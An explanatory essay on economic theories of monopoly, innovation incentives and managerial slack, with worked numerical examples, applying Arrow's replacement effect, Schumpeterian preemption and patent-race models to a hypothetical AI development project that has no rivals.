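# Monopoly, innovation and managerial slack in economics, and what they imply for an AI project without rivals

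## What the theories measure and what an uncontested AI project is

A monopoly is a market with only one seller. Almost all economists agree that a monopolist charges more and sells less than competing firms would. They disagree much more about how monopoly affects innovation and effort. John Hicks suggested in 1935 that monopolists take part of their profit as a quiet life. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some hold on their markets produce a great deal of technical progress. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm, because it already earns a profit. In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein coined the term X-inefficiency for the gap between a firm's actual costs and the lowest costs it could reach with the same inputs.

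All four had ordinary firms in mind. Their arguments are now relevant to artificial intelligence because several proposals for governing it would put the most advanced development into a single project without competitors. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a project run by several governments with regulated private enterprise. It lists a greater chance of a monopoly as one advantage of the international project, because a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'. It lists reduced innovation as one drawback. Both expectations depend on how an organisation behaves when nobody can overtake it, which economists have argued about since Hicks.

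### A market with one seller

An invented market with round numbers makes the mechanisms easy to compare. The quantity that buyers demand is 100 minus the price, so at a price of 70 they buy 30 units. Each unit costs 60 to make, however many a firm makes. A monopolist's profit is its margin times its sales:

profit = (price − 60) × (100 − price)

Raising the price by 1 earns the monopolist 1 more on every unit it still sells but loses it one sale. Its profit is highest at a price of 80, where it sells 20 units at a margin of 20 and earns 400. It would earn 399 either at 79, selling 21 units at a margin of 19, or at 81, selling 19 units at a margin of 21.

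Now suppose that several firms sell the same good, each with a unit cost of 60. A firm that charges 80 loses its customers to one that charges 79, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 60. Buyers then take 40 units and the firms earn no economic profit. Their costs already include an ordinary return to investors, so the firms survive, but their owners do no better than they would have done elsewhere.

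Buyers lose more from the monopoly than the monopolist gains. A buyer's gain on each unit is the difference between the most they would have paid and the actual price. Added up over all units sold, this gain is 800 under competition and 200 under monopoly. Of the 600 that buyers lose, the monopolist gets 400. Nobody gets the other 200, because some sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. This is the standard case against monopoly. It takes the technology as given, so it leaves out inventions that would lower the unit cost of 60 or offer buyers something they want more.

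A secure monopoly is a sole seller that no entrant or rival innovator can displace during the period considered. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the research on competition and innovation, describes Arrow's case as a monopoly "unexposed to competition for existing and new technologies". A monopoly needs both protections to be secure, because a company can own the only patent on today's product and still lose the market to somebody who invents a better one. A monopoly that will face a rival if someone else innovates first is a threatened monopoly, and its reasons to innovate are quite different from a secure monopoly's.

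### How economists measure competition

The crudest measure is the number of firms. It treats a market with one giant and nine tiny sellers the same as a market with ten equal ones, so competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an index of 2,600. A single firm produces the maximum of 10,000, and many small firms produce a figure near zero. American authorities currently call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, so a market of five equal firms, with an index of 2,000, counts as highly concentrated now but did not under those guidelines.

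The Lerner index uses prices instead of market shares. It is the gap between price and marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by the price. The monopolist in the invented market has a Lerner index of (80 − 60) / 80, or 0.25, and the competitive firms have an index of zero.

These measures can give very different results. If the invented market has just two firms, each with half the sales, the HHI is 5,000, far into the range that worries the authorities. But if the two firms undercut each other as described above, the price still falls to 60 and the Lerner index is zero.

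In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) argues that market concentration has always been a weaker guide to rivalry in research than to rivalry for current sales. A firm's current sales may be a poor measure of its ability to invent. Research is also largely a fixed cost, which stays the same however much the firm sells, so industries that depend on research tend to end up with a few large firms. And a successful inventor may take most of the market, in which case a high concentration index is the result of intense competition.

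In 2003 and 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed a merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The first to succeed would have created the market, so there were no market shares from which to calculate concentration. The two were clearly rivals, though, and the merger ended their rivalry. The Commission allowed it, and its chairman explained that research had established no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts that statement as far as it goes but thinks the decision may well have been wrong. When the only two firms in a line of research merge, he would presume harm unless they can show an offsetting gain.

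Shapiro proposes looking at two other things. Contestability is the extent to which profitable sales move to whoever offers customers more. It is low where customers have strong brand loyalties or find it hard to switch. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep, and it is low where others can copy quickly. Shapiro attributes much of the confusion in the literature to models in which "more competition" means faster imitation. These models find that competition discourages innovation, but they actually vary appropriability. Weakening patents and breaking up a monopoly would both count as "more competition" in ordinary speech, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

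### How much, which kind, and how hard

People who ask whether monopoly is good for innovation are often asking three questions: how much a firm invests in innovation, which kind it chooses, and how hard its people work for a given budget.

Most of the famous theory concerns the amount of investment. Its basic tool is a subtraction. The incentive to innovate, as Gilbert defines it, is the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Arrow's argument and the main arguments on Schumpeter's side are about the size of the two terms, and so are later models in which firms innovate to get away from close rivals. (Schumpeter also thought that large firms could finance research more easily, which concerns their means and not their incentive.)

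Economists have paid less attention to the kind of innovation. They usually distinguish process innovation, which lowers the cost of making an existing good, from product innovation, which creates a new or better one. A process innovation is fairly easy to value, since a small one is worth the saving on each unit times the number of units. A product innovation is harder to value, partly because a monopolist can sell the new product to customers who will pay for it and the old one to the rest, and so extract more from its customers than it could with the new product alone. For this reason Gilbert finds no general rule that a monopolist has less incentive than a competitor to develop new products, even though Arrow's result holds for process innovations under its assumptions. Theories of how a monopolist sets quality or safety also belong here, since they cover what a firm improves as well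 as how much it spends.

Hicks and Leibenstein wrote about effort. The models behind the subtraction mostly leave effort out, because they treat the firm as a single person who wants profit. Gilbert compares the monopolist with a competitor after "assuming away differences in managerial efficiency", which is reasonable when the question is how much to invest.

In real companies, the people who own the profit usually aren't the ones who make the decisions. Shareholders get what is left after the bills are paid, so they gain from every cost cut. A salaried manager gets little or none of that gain but has to do the unpleasant work, such as arguing with suppliers, closing departments and staying late. Managers may also want things other than ease. Some would like a bigger organisation or the prestige of a spectacular project, and will spend the owners' money to get it.

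Managerial slack is the effort or cost control that managers could supply but don't. Owners could order managers to do better if they could see how well the managers were doing, but they mostly see profit, which also depends on demand, input prices and luck. If the monopolist in the invented market reports a profit of 350 one year instead of 400, its shareholders cannot tell from that figure whether customers bought less or the managers let costs rise. Bonuses, share options, boards and takeovers exist partly to address this problem.

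### An AI project that nobody can catch

Capability research is work to make AI systems able to do more, for example by using larger training runs, improving learning algorithms or building systems that can carry out longer tasks. Alignment research is work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. It includes tests of whether a system behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is checking, and methods for working out from a system's internal computations what goal it is pursuing. The two overlap. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it follow instructions more reliably and also makes it a more useful product. Still, a developer with a fixed number of researchers and chips has to divide them between the two, and that division is a choice about which kind of innovation to pursue.

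A hypothetical example shows why budget, choice and effort should be considered separately. Suppose a project spends 80 on capability research and 20 on alignment research. After its last competitor drops out, its budget rises to 150 and the whole increase goes to capabilities, but effort slackens so that each unit of money buys a third less work. The total amount of work is still 100, but alignment work has fallen from 20 to about 13. Someone who looked only at the research budget would conclude that monopoly had increased innovation.

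An uncontested project is an AI developer that no rival can catch during the period considered. It could be a private firm. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes one version, a publicly traded American company open to investors worldwide. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can.) Governments could give this company a big lead through subsidies, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust enforcement while it bought them up.

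A state could also run the project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, or several states could form a consortium. Under the plan that Forethought favours, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, eight allies would join it as founding members, and all members would ban frontier training runs (the training of the most advanced models) outside the project. Proposals for international projects generally require all frontier development to happen inside them, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A project led by the United Nations would be broader and, in Forethought's view, less feasible. These projects are all hypothetical, and Bostrom noted in June 2025 that no government or international body was publicly known to operate a frontier AGI effort.

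The project's legal form does not determine who does the work. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* bases its proposal on the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Member states governed Intelsat, but a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for its first 15 years. The AGI version would likewise contract development out to one or more AI companies. Nine governments would then have roughly the role of shareholders and the contractor's executives that of managers, and the governments would have the same difficulty telling the executives' effort from luck.

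A single project can still have rivals. A sole Western project with a Chinese competitor close behind, for example, is a threatened monopoly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that merging all Western projects would end the competition among them but might also push China to speed up, or to try harder to steal the trained models.

How long the monopoly lasts also matters. Forethought's international plan asks for at least a short-term monopoly, on the grounds that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. At the other extreme, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI progress accelerates so sharply that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. A project that expects rivals in six months probably behaves more like a threatened monopoly than a secure one, because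 what it invents now determines its position when they arrive.

A project could also be uncontested in development but face, or create, plenty of competition in sales. Forethought suggests, for example, that a single Western project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The HHI for AI services might then be quite low even though only one organisation in the world was building frontier systems, which is the reverse of the Pompe disease case.

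Finally, profit may not be the project's main goal. Bostrom assumes that profit would matter a good deal to his AGI company, but he expects its shareholders' other interests to count for more than in a typical company, since its products could change their lives in ways that dividends do not capture. A ministry or a consortium may have no shareholders. Its leaders have other things to gain or lose, such as budgets, national security, reputation and control over the technology. A theory based on the monopolist's 400 applies to them only to the extent that one of these takes the place of the money.

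## Why a secure monopolist gains less from innovating

In a few pages of *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention. Most of the paper is about the broader question of why markets fund too little research. Those few pages became famous partly because the conclusion holds even for inventions that leave the monopolist richer than any competitor could become.

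### Arrow's comparison

Arrow compares two industries that sell the same good and start with the same unit cost. In the monopoly, one firm sells the good and only that firm can invent. In the competitive industry, many firms sell it, and an inventor charges them a royalty on each unit they make with the new method. Arrow assumes that nobody copies the invention without paying. He knew this was unrealistic, and wrote in the same paper that patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to let inventors collect everything they were owed. He ignored the problem so that the two industries would differ only in market structure.

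Arrow assumes that the monopoly is secure. If new firms could enter with innovations of their own, he would consider the industry closer to competition, no matter how large the current seller's share.

In the invented market from the previous section, buyers demand 100 minus the price and each unit costs 60 to make. If a new process cut the unit cost to 50, the monopolist would lower its price from 80 to 75 and sell 25 units at a margin of 25, for a profit of 625. But it already earns 400, so the process is worth only 225 to it.

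The competitive firms sell 40 units at a price of 60. An inventor can charge them a royalty of at most 10 per unit, because at a higher royalty they would go back to the old method. Their costs including the royalty are still 60, so the price and sales stay the same, and the inventor collects 400. An inventor selling to competitive firms would therefore spend up to 400 on the research, while the monopolist would spend only up to 225.

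The monopolist does have one advantage. It owns the old technology as well as the new one, so nobody can use the old technology to hold down its price, and it ends up with 625 where the inventor gets 400. This advantage is never enough, because the monopolist applies the saving to fewer units. It saves 10 on each of the 20 units it already sells, which is 200, and makes another 25 by selling five more. The inventor collects 10 on each of 40 units. More generally, if the process saves *s* per unit and *s* is no more than 40:

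monopolist's gain = 20*s* + *s*²/4

inventor's royalties = 40*s*

A monopolist will still innovate if the research is cheap enough. If it costs 100, both the monopolist and the inventor will do it, and if it costs 500, neither will. Market structure makes a difference only when the cost is between 225 and 400, where the research would happen under competition but not under monopoly.

### Drastic innovations

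If the new process instead cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist would charge 55. This is below the old unit cost of 60, so competition from the old technology would not limit the price, which makes the innovation drastic. The monopolist would sell 45 units at a margin of 45 and earn 2,025, a gain of 1,625. The inventor would also earn 2,025 by charging a royalty of 45, which brings the competitive price to 55. The inventor's gain is larger by 400, the profit that the monopolist was already earning.

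Arrow concluded that "preinvention monopoly power acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation". Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect. Shapiro explains that a monopolist that innovates merely replaces itself, while a competitive firm that innovates takes over a market in which it used to earn no economic profit.

How strong the disincentive is depends on the size of the invention. These are the figures for five possible inventions in the same market:

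| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's royalties | Difference | Monopolist's gain as a share of the royalties | Potential gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 19.75 | 51% | 40.5 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 175 | 56% | 450 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 300 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 | 75% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 400 | 80% | 3,250 |

The difference grows until it reaches the old profit of 400, then stays there, while the monopolist's gain as a share of the inventor's keeps rising. Arrow proved that both patterns hold generally. For a very small saving, the ratio of the inventor's incentive to the monopolist's is the ratio of competitive to monopoly output, here 40 to 20.

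A monopolist therefore has about half as much incentive as the inventor to cut its costs by 1, but four fifths as much to make the invention that cuts them to 10. "Strong disincentive" seems to me too strong a term when the invention is worth far more than the old profit. The effect also requires an existing profit to replace. An AI project that has not yet sold anything has none, so the effect can discourage its later systems but not its first.

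### What society would pay for

Competition doesn't produce enough research either. The last column shows the potential gain, which is how much better off everybody together would be if the good sold at its new unit cost. With a unit cost of 50, the buyers of the first 40 units would save 10 each, or 400 in total, and ten extra units would be worth 50 more to their buyers than they cost to make. The inventor cannot collect that 50, because a royalty of 10 keeps the price at 60 and nobody buys the extra units. Research that costs 420 would be worth doing for society, but no inventor would pay for it because the royalties would come to only 400.

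Arrow also suspected a bias against major inventions. When the unit cost falls to 10, a royalty of 45 makes the price 55, down from 60, and buyers gain 212.5 that the inventor doesn't get. If the research costs 2,100, the inventor would lose 75 by doing it. The buyers could cover that loss and still gain 137.5, but the inventor has no way to charge them for it.

Arrow's remedy was for the government, or some other body that doesn't work for profit, to finance research. That would remove the financial replacement effect, but Arrow acknowledged that the funder would then have to decide how much to spend and make sure the researchers spent it well. He could suggest little for the first problem beyond estimating the returns to past research. For the second, he looked at military research, where the government typically covered a contractor's costs and added a fixed fee. He thought this doubtless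 led to abuses, but that contractors still had some reason to perform well because they wanted to win the next contract. A sole AI contractor might not worry much about the next contract if nobody else could take it.

### Lost production during the changeover

A monopolist may also have more to lose while adopting a new technology. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008) observe in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* that firms often have serious trouble fitting new technology into their operations, and sometimes have to cut output while they do it. A firm loses its margin on every unit it fails to sell during the changeover, so the changeover costs more when margins are higher.

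Suppose that the figures in the invented market are annual and that installing a new process stops production for three months. The monopolist loses 100, a quarter of its yearly profit, while a competitive firm loses no economic profit because it wasn't earning any. If the process cuts the unit cost from 60 to 59, the monopolist gains only 20.25 a year and needs almost five years to make up for the stoppage. If the process cuts the unit cost to 50, the monopolist needs less than six months.

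This argument differs from Arrow's, which concerns the old profit that a new technology permanently replaces. Here the firm loses some of its old profit during the changeover, before the new technology has earned anything. A monopolist would face this cost even if it got the technology for free. The difference matters because economists have found many assumptions under which Arrow's conclusion fails and more competition leads to less innovation. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz report that when they add switchover disruptions to the standard models, competition again leads to more adoption. They also think their theory accounts for evidence that competition speeds up adoption, which the standard models cannot explain.

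The strength of this argument depends on how disruptive adoption is. A factory that has to tear out one production line to install another may lose months of sales. A firm that can keep the old line running until the new one works loses very little, and a firm whose customers are willing to wait delays its sales rather than losing them. The argument is strongest for modest improvements that are disruptive to install.

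### New products that sell alongside the old one

Arrow's proof covers innovations that make the same good cheaper to produce. A new product often sells alongside the old one, and then comparing total output no longer shows who gains more from innovating. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, identify two opposing forces. The replacement effect lowers the monopolist's gain, because its new product takes sales from its old one. But the monopolist sets both prices, so it can raise the price of the old product and still keep the customers who switch to the new one.

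A small example shows how the second force can win. Twenty people each buy one unit of a good that costs 30 to make. Ten keen buyers value it at 100 and ten ordinary buyers value it at 80. A monopolist charges 80, sells to all twenty and earns 1,000. (If it charged 100, it would sell only to the keen buyers and earn 700.)

Someone now develops a basic version that costs 12 to make, which the keen buyers value at 80 and the ordinary buyers at 64. The monopolist can sell it to the ordinary buyers at 64, for a margin of 52 instead of the previous 50. It can also raise the price of the regular version to 84, because the keen buyers would be no better off switching to the basic one. Its profit rises by 60, to 1,060. Only 20 of that gain comes from the better margin on the basic version. The other 40 comes from charging the ten keen buyers 4 more each for the product they were already buying.

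An entrant facing competitive sellers of the regular version would gain only a third as much as the monopolist from developing the basic version. Those sellers charge 30, which leaves an ordinary buyer with a benefit of 50. To match that, the entrant has to sell the basic version at 14. It makes 2 on each of ten units, or 20 in total.

The example depends on everybody already buying. Economists call a market covered when a slightly lower price for the cheapest product would bring in no new customers. Moresi and Schwartz prove that in a covered market, with customers spread evenly between those who care least about quality and those who care most, a secure monopolist always gains more from adding a lower-quality product than an entrant facing competitive sellers would. The monopolist also gains 2.25 times as much as an entrant facing a single seller of the old product, even though that seller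 would compete much less aggressively. They suggest this may roughly describe a maker of expensive smartphones that adds a cheaper model with less memory and a slower processor, once most people who want a smartphone have one.

If some potential customers still buy nothing, a monopolist may gain more or less from innovating than an entrant facing competitive sellers, depending on how much customers care about quality. In one set of calculations, the entrant always gains 0.042, while the monopolist gains between 0.037, when most customers care little about quality, and 0.055, when most care a lot. An entrant facing a single seller gains more than either in all of these cases.

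The monopolist gains the same amount from a new, higher-quality product as an entrant facing competitive sellers of the old one. The amount people will pay to upgrade depends on how much better the new product is, not on the price of the basic one, so upgrades earn the same profit whether the basic product sells at cost or at a monopoly price. Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey found this in 1998 for markets where some consumers buy nothing, and Moresi and Schwartz extended it to markets where everyone buys. But an entrant facing a single seller of the old product would gain more than the monopolist, so letting one outsider develop the better product would still strengthen the incentive to innovate.

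All these results assume that the old product stays on sale. If the new product is so good that the old one no longer limits its price, the innovation is drastic and Arrow's subtraction applies again.

| Innovation | Secure monopolist's gain, compared with an innovator facing competitive sellers of the old technology |
|---|---|
| Any drastic innovation | Smaller by the whole of the old profit |
| Cheaper way to make the same good | Smaller |
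| Better product, with the old one still on sale | Equal |
| Lower-quality product, market not covered | Smaller, equal or larger |
| Lower-quality product, covered market | Larger |
| Product for different tastes, covered market | Larger |

The last two rows favour monopoly less than they appear to. In the example, the monopolist gains 60 and the keen buyers lose 40, so society gains only 20 before development costs. If development costs 50, the monopolist will go ahead and society will be 30 worse off. Moresi and Schwartz find that consumers do worse under monopoly than under competition in every case they analyse, including those where only a monopolist would introduce the product. They also say that their model is too simple for strong policy conclusions, partly because it leaves out slack inside the monopoly.

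### When outsiders can do the research

Economists have carried Arrow's argument into models of long-run growth. In the standard Schumpeterian models, growth comes from a series of inventions, each of which makes the last one obsolete. Most economists took these models to imply that the current patent holder does no research, since a success would destroy the value of its own patent. Yet established firms do plenty of research. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) cites a study of patents granted between 1978 and 1991, in which firms that had already innovated in the same industry received 70 percent of the patents in Germany, 68 percent in the United States, 62 percent in Japan, and 39 percent in Italy, the lowest of the six countries.

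Most critics responded by giving the patent holder an advantage in research, but Cozzi argues that the models never had that implication. The models assume that anyone can do research equally well, that research firms of all sizes are equally efficient, and that all firms hire from the same pool of skilled workers. Under these assumptions, the market determines the total amount of research, so if the patent holder hires one more researcher, somebody else hires one fewer.

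Suppose the market supports 20 researchers, each with a 1 percent chance this year of making the next invention. The new patent would be worth 1,000, so a researcher is worth 10 and earns that as a wage. The current patent is worth 400. On the usual reading, a patent holder that hires a researcher gets a 1 percent chance of gaining 1,000 but also adds 1 percentage point to the risk of losing 400. The researcher is therefore worth only 6 to the patent holder, which doesn't hire because the wage is 10.

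On Cozzi's reading, the risk to the old patent is about 20 percent because there will be 20 researchers whether or not the patent holder hires any. Hiring one gives the patent holder a 1 percent chance of the prize without increasing that risk. The researcher is therefore worth 10 to the patent holder, the same as to everybody else, and the patent holder doesn't care whether it employs none of the 20 or all of them. This fits the untidy patent figures, but such figures can't easily contradict a theory that allows any amount of research by established firms.

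The objection also depends on open competition for researchers. Cozzi accepts that his result would change if research depended on resources that firms could not trade, and that other models are more suitable if the market leader has market power in hiring researchers. Both exceptions seem quite likely to apply in frontier AI, where a developer's own models and accumulated data help it build the next ones.

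More importantly, Cozzi's patent holder is not a secure monopolist, because outsiders can always do the research. That possibility keeps total research up even if they do none of it. If nobody else could do research, he writes, the monopolist would consider the loss of its old profit, and innovation might fall severely. His argument explains why firms like those in the patent figures keep inventing, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a monopolist that controls all research. Forethought's international plan would create that kind of control over frontier AI if its ban on outside training runs worked.

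## Why size, kept profits and the threat of entry can favour the monopolist

Arrow assumed that a monopolist has no rivals in research and that an inventor in a competitive industry can collect royalties from the whole industry. If either assumption changes, the monopolist may have the stronger incentive to innovate. Joseph Schumpeter had made the most famous case for large firms twenty years before Arrow wrote, and in the 1980s economists worked out when a monopolist under threat would outspend its challenger.

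### Schumpeter's case for large firms

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and new methods, which can put an established firm out of business. A small shop has more to fear from a supermarket than from another small shop. He called this process creative destruction, and complained that economists instead studied firms that sell similar goods and undercut each other. He wanted them to judge an economic system by its record over decades, not by its prices at one moment.

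Firms with some market power might do better by that standard because they are financially stronger, so they can pay for bigger projects, and because they can keep more of what they gain. If competitors could copy a new product immediately, its developer might never recover the cost of developing it. Schumpeter therefore saw patents, secrecy, long contracts and even some restrictions on output as a kind of insurance for investors, and compared them to the brakes that allow motorists to drive faster. A few innovators also earn far more than was needed to justify their investment. He called these cases "the baits that lure capital on to untried trails", because they also attract many people who will fail. By his account, about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s made losses, no profit, or too little profit to have justified the effort if they had known in advance.

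Size can also help because a large firm can use an improvement on more output. Suppose ten firms sell 4 units each in the competitive version of the invented market, and none can expand or license an invention to the others. A process that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50 would save a firm only 40. If the research costs 100, none of the ten will do it, but a monopolist that gains 225 will. Arrow's inventor had a stronger incentive than the monopolist only because it could charge all ten firms.

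Shapiro cites a survey by Wesley Cohen that partly supports this. Among firms in the same industry that do research, research spending typically rises in proportion to size, and larger firms devote a larger share of it to improving processes and making incremental changes. But the number of innovations rises more slowly than size, so large firms don't appear to get more inventions for their money. Shapiro also thinks the argument about finance is much weaker now that small firms can raise venture capital.

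One of Schumpeter's examples was the Aluminum Company of America, which most economists of the time called a monopoly. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell by about 88 percent and its output rose from 30 to 103,400 tonnes. He pointed out that anyone who criticised this record had to assume that many competing firms would have done about as well. He had to assume that they would have done worse, and a single company's history can't show whether he was right.

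Schumpeter's favourable view of monopoly applies to monopolies under threat. He wrote that "a monopoly position is in general no cushion to sleep on", because a firm has to stay alert to keep it. He accepted that some monopolies had become complacent anyway, and that a cartel covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress. He thought lasting monopolies were extremely rare unless public authority supported them. An international AI project whose members banned frontier training runs everywhere else would fall under that exception, because governments would protect its monopoly.

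### What a threatened monopolist would pay

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled how the threat of entry affects a monopolist's incentive to innovate. As Gilbert describes the model, a monopolist and a potential entrant both want the patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more on research gets it. The entrant can't enter the market without the patent.

Suppose again that a new process cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50. If the incumbent gets the patent, it remains the only seller and earns 625. If the entrant gets it, the market has two sellers, and their profits depend on how they compete. In one common model, each firm decides how many units to make, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take everything. Given what the other firm makes, each firm earns most by choosing:

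entrant's quantity = (100 − 50 − incumbent's quantity) / 2

incumbent's quantity = (100 − 60 − entrant's quantity) / 2

Both equations hold when the entrant makes 20 units and the incumbent makes 10. The price is then 70. The entrant's profit is 20 per unit, or 400 in total, and the incumbent's is 10 per unit, or 100 in total.

The entrant would pay up to 400 for the patent, since it earns nothing without it. The incumbent would pay up to 525, the difference between 625 and 100. Without the threat of entry, the incumbent would pay only 225, because it could keep earning 400 without the new process. With the threat, it stands to lose most of that 400 if it doesn't innovate, so its existing profit reduces its incentive to innovate much less.

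This is the preemption effect. The incumbent can outbid the entrant because a monopolist earns 625 while the two firms together earn only 500, and the incumbent's highest bid exceeds the entrant's by the difference, 125. The incumbent loses this advantage if the innovation is drastic. If the new unit cost is 10, an entrant with the patent would charge 55, and the incumbent could not sell anything at a profit. Either firm would earn 2,025 with the patent and nothing without it, so both would bid up to 2,025.

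Preemption doesn't necessarily benefit buyers. Suppose the new process has a unit cost of 65, higher than the incumbent's current cost. An entrant using it would earn 100 and reduce the incumbent's profit from 400 to 225. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 175 for a patent it would never use, while the entrant would pay at most 100. Anyone who measured innovation by research spending or patents would count this in favour of monopoly.

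Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on nobody selling the patent afterwards. If the entrant won the patent on the process with a unit cost of 50, the two firms could together earn another 125 if the entrant sold it to the incumbent and stayed out. If they split this equally, winning is worth 462.5 to the entrant. The incumbent would have 162.5 if it lost, so winning is worth 462.5 to it as well. The two values are equal however the firms divide the 125, and the firm that can do the research more cheaply wins. The market still ends up with one seller, but an outsider may have done the research.

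Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, adds that preemption is unlikely to matter if the incumbent already has competitors, can't block every plausible route to a rival invention, or would be slow to innovate even with a head start. The evidence he cites is mixed. Studies of American hospitals and British manufacturers found behaviour consistent with preemption, but a study of chemical producers found that they rarely built spare capacity to keep entrants out. (That study concerned factories, so it is only indirect evidence about research.)

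### When nobody knows who will succeed

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the entrant is certain to get the patent unless the incumbent outspends it. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, built a model in which research spending improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee success. In it, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half the time. She concluded that monopolies were much less likely to persist than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

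Uncertainty makes the old profit matter again. The incumbent continues to collect it until somebody succeeds, so an early success of its own would replace income that it might have enjoyed for years. The invented market shows how much this matters. Treat the profits as annual and suppose that the interest rate is 10 percent, so that a permanent income is worth ten times its annual amount. If the incumbent leaves the research to the challenger, it earns 400 a year until the challenger succeeds. After that it earns 100 a year if the new unit cost is 50, and nothing if it is 10. If the challenger succeeds at a constant rate of *h* per year, the incumbent's position is worth:

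(400 + 1,000*h*) / (0.1 + *h*) when the new unit cost is 50

400 / (0.1 + *h*) when the new unit cost is 10

If the incumbent innovated today instead, it would have 6,250 in the first case and 20,250 in the second. The table shows how much it would gain.

| Average wait until the challenger succeeds | Incumbent's gain, new unit cost of 50 | Incumbent's gain, new unit cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger never succeeds | 2,250 | 16,250 |
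| 20 years | 3,250 | 17,583 |
| 10 years | 3,750 | 18,250 |
| 5 years | 4,250 | 18,917 |
| 2 years | 4,750 | 19,583 |
| No wait | 5,250 | 20,250 |
| *Challenger's gain from innovating today* | *4,000* | *20,250* |

The first row shows Arrow's secure monopolist, and the "no wait" row shows Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent. With the drastic innovation, the incumbent has less to gain than the challenger unless the challenger would succeed at once. With the smaller innovation, the incumbent has more to gain if the expected wait is below about seven years.

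The table leaves out how each firm in Reinganum's model adjusts its spending to the other's, but the fuller models have a similar pattern. Gilbert reports that Reinganum's ranking holds for drastic innovations and some smaller ones. When the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

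An AI project's incentives therefore depend on the size of its lead as well as on whether it has any rivals. If its nearest rival is twenty years behind, its incentives are fairly close to those of a secure monopolist, but with a rival two years behind they are much closer to those of a firm bidding to keep an entrant out. The seven-year threshold comes from the invented market and has no significance for AI.

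The standard models of uncertain research also assume that firms learn nothing from their failures, so a firm with ten years of experience has no better chance than a newcomer that spends the same amount. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a contest isn't a race, since nobody can pull ahead. When research is predictable and past work counts, even a tiny lead can decide the race, because the followers know they cannot win and give up. Gilbert compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which can block the wind for the boats behind and doesn't need to put up more sail.

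A leader that discourages its rivals so completely also loses the preemption effect. It can act as if they didn't exist, which puts it back in the position of Arrow's monopolist. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert also describes, a leader may ease off and rely on its accumulated knowledge while a follower works harder to catch up. Frontier AI probably falls between the extremes, since a developer's past models and data help it build new ones but nobody can reliably predict which research will succeed.

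### Reconciling Arrow and Schumpeter

Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter were both right. He adds synergies to the principles of contestability and appropriability, because firms can often innovate better by combining complementary assets. A small company with a promising drug, for example, may need a larger one's distribution network and experience with clinical trials. Synergies concern a firm's ability to innovate, while the other two principles concern its incentive.

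He splits the incentive into three parts:

gain = sales without innovating × rise in margin + margin without innovating × rise in sales + rise in margin × rise in sales

If a monopolist doesn't innovate, its profit may fall below today's level because a rival may innovate instead. With the process that has a unit cost of 50, either a secure or a threatened monopolist would sell 25 units at a margin of 25, for a profit of 625. Without it, the secure monopolist would sell 20 units at a margin of 20, for a profit of 400, so it gains 225 by innovating. The threatened monopolist would sell only 10 units at a margin of 10, for a profit of 100, so it gains 525. The threat more than doubles the incentive to innovate, entirely because it lowers the profit from not innovating.

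Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, draws the same distinction by timing. Arrow was concerned with competition before an innovation, which lowers the profit a firm would earn without innovating, while Schumpeter was concerned with competition afterwards, which lowers the reward for innovating. Many later models change both at once and produce complicated results, such as an inverted U in which innovation is highest at an intermediate level of competition. Whinston agrees with Shapiro that economists can still predict the effects of a particular merger.

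He would start by asking how each firm's research affects the other. If one firm's inventions take the other's customers, the merged firm will have less reason to make them. But it may have more reason if they help the other firm make the next ones, because it will get that benefit too. A merger of AI developers would probably have both effects, since they compete for the same customers and build on each other's ideas.

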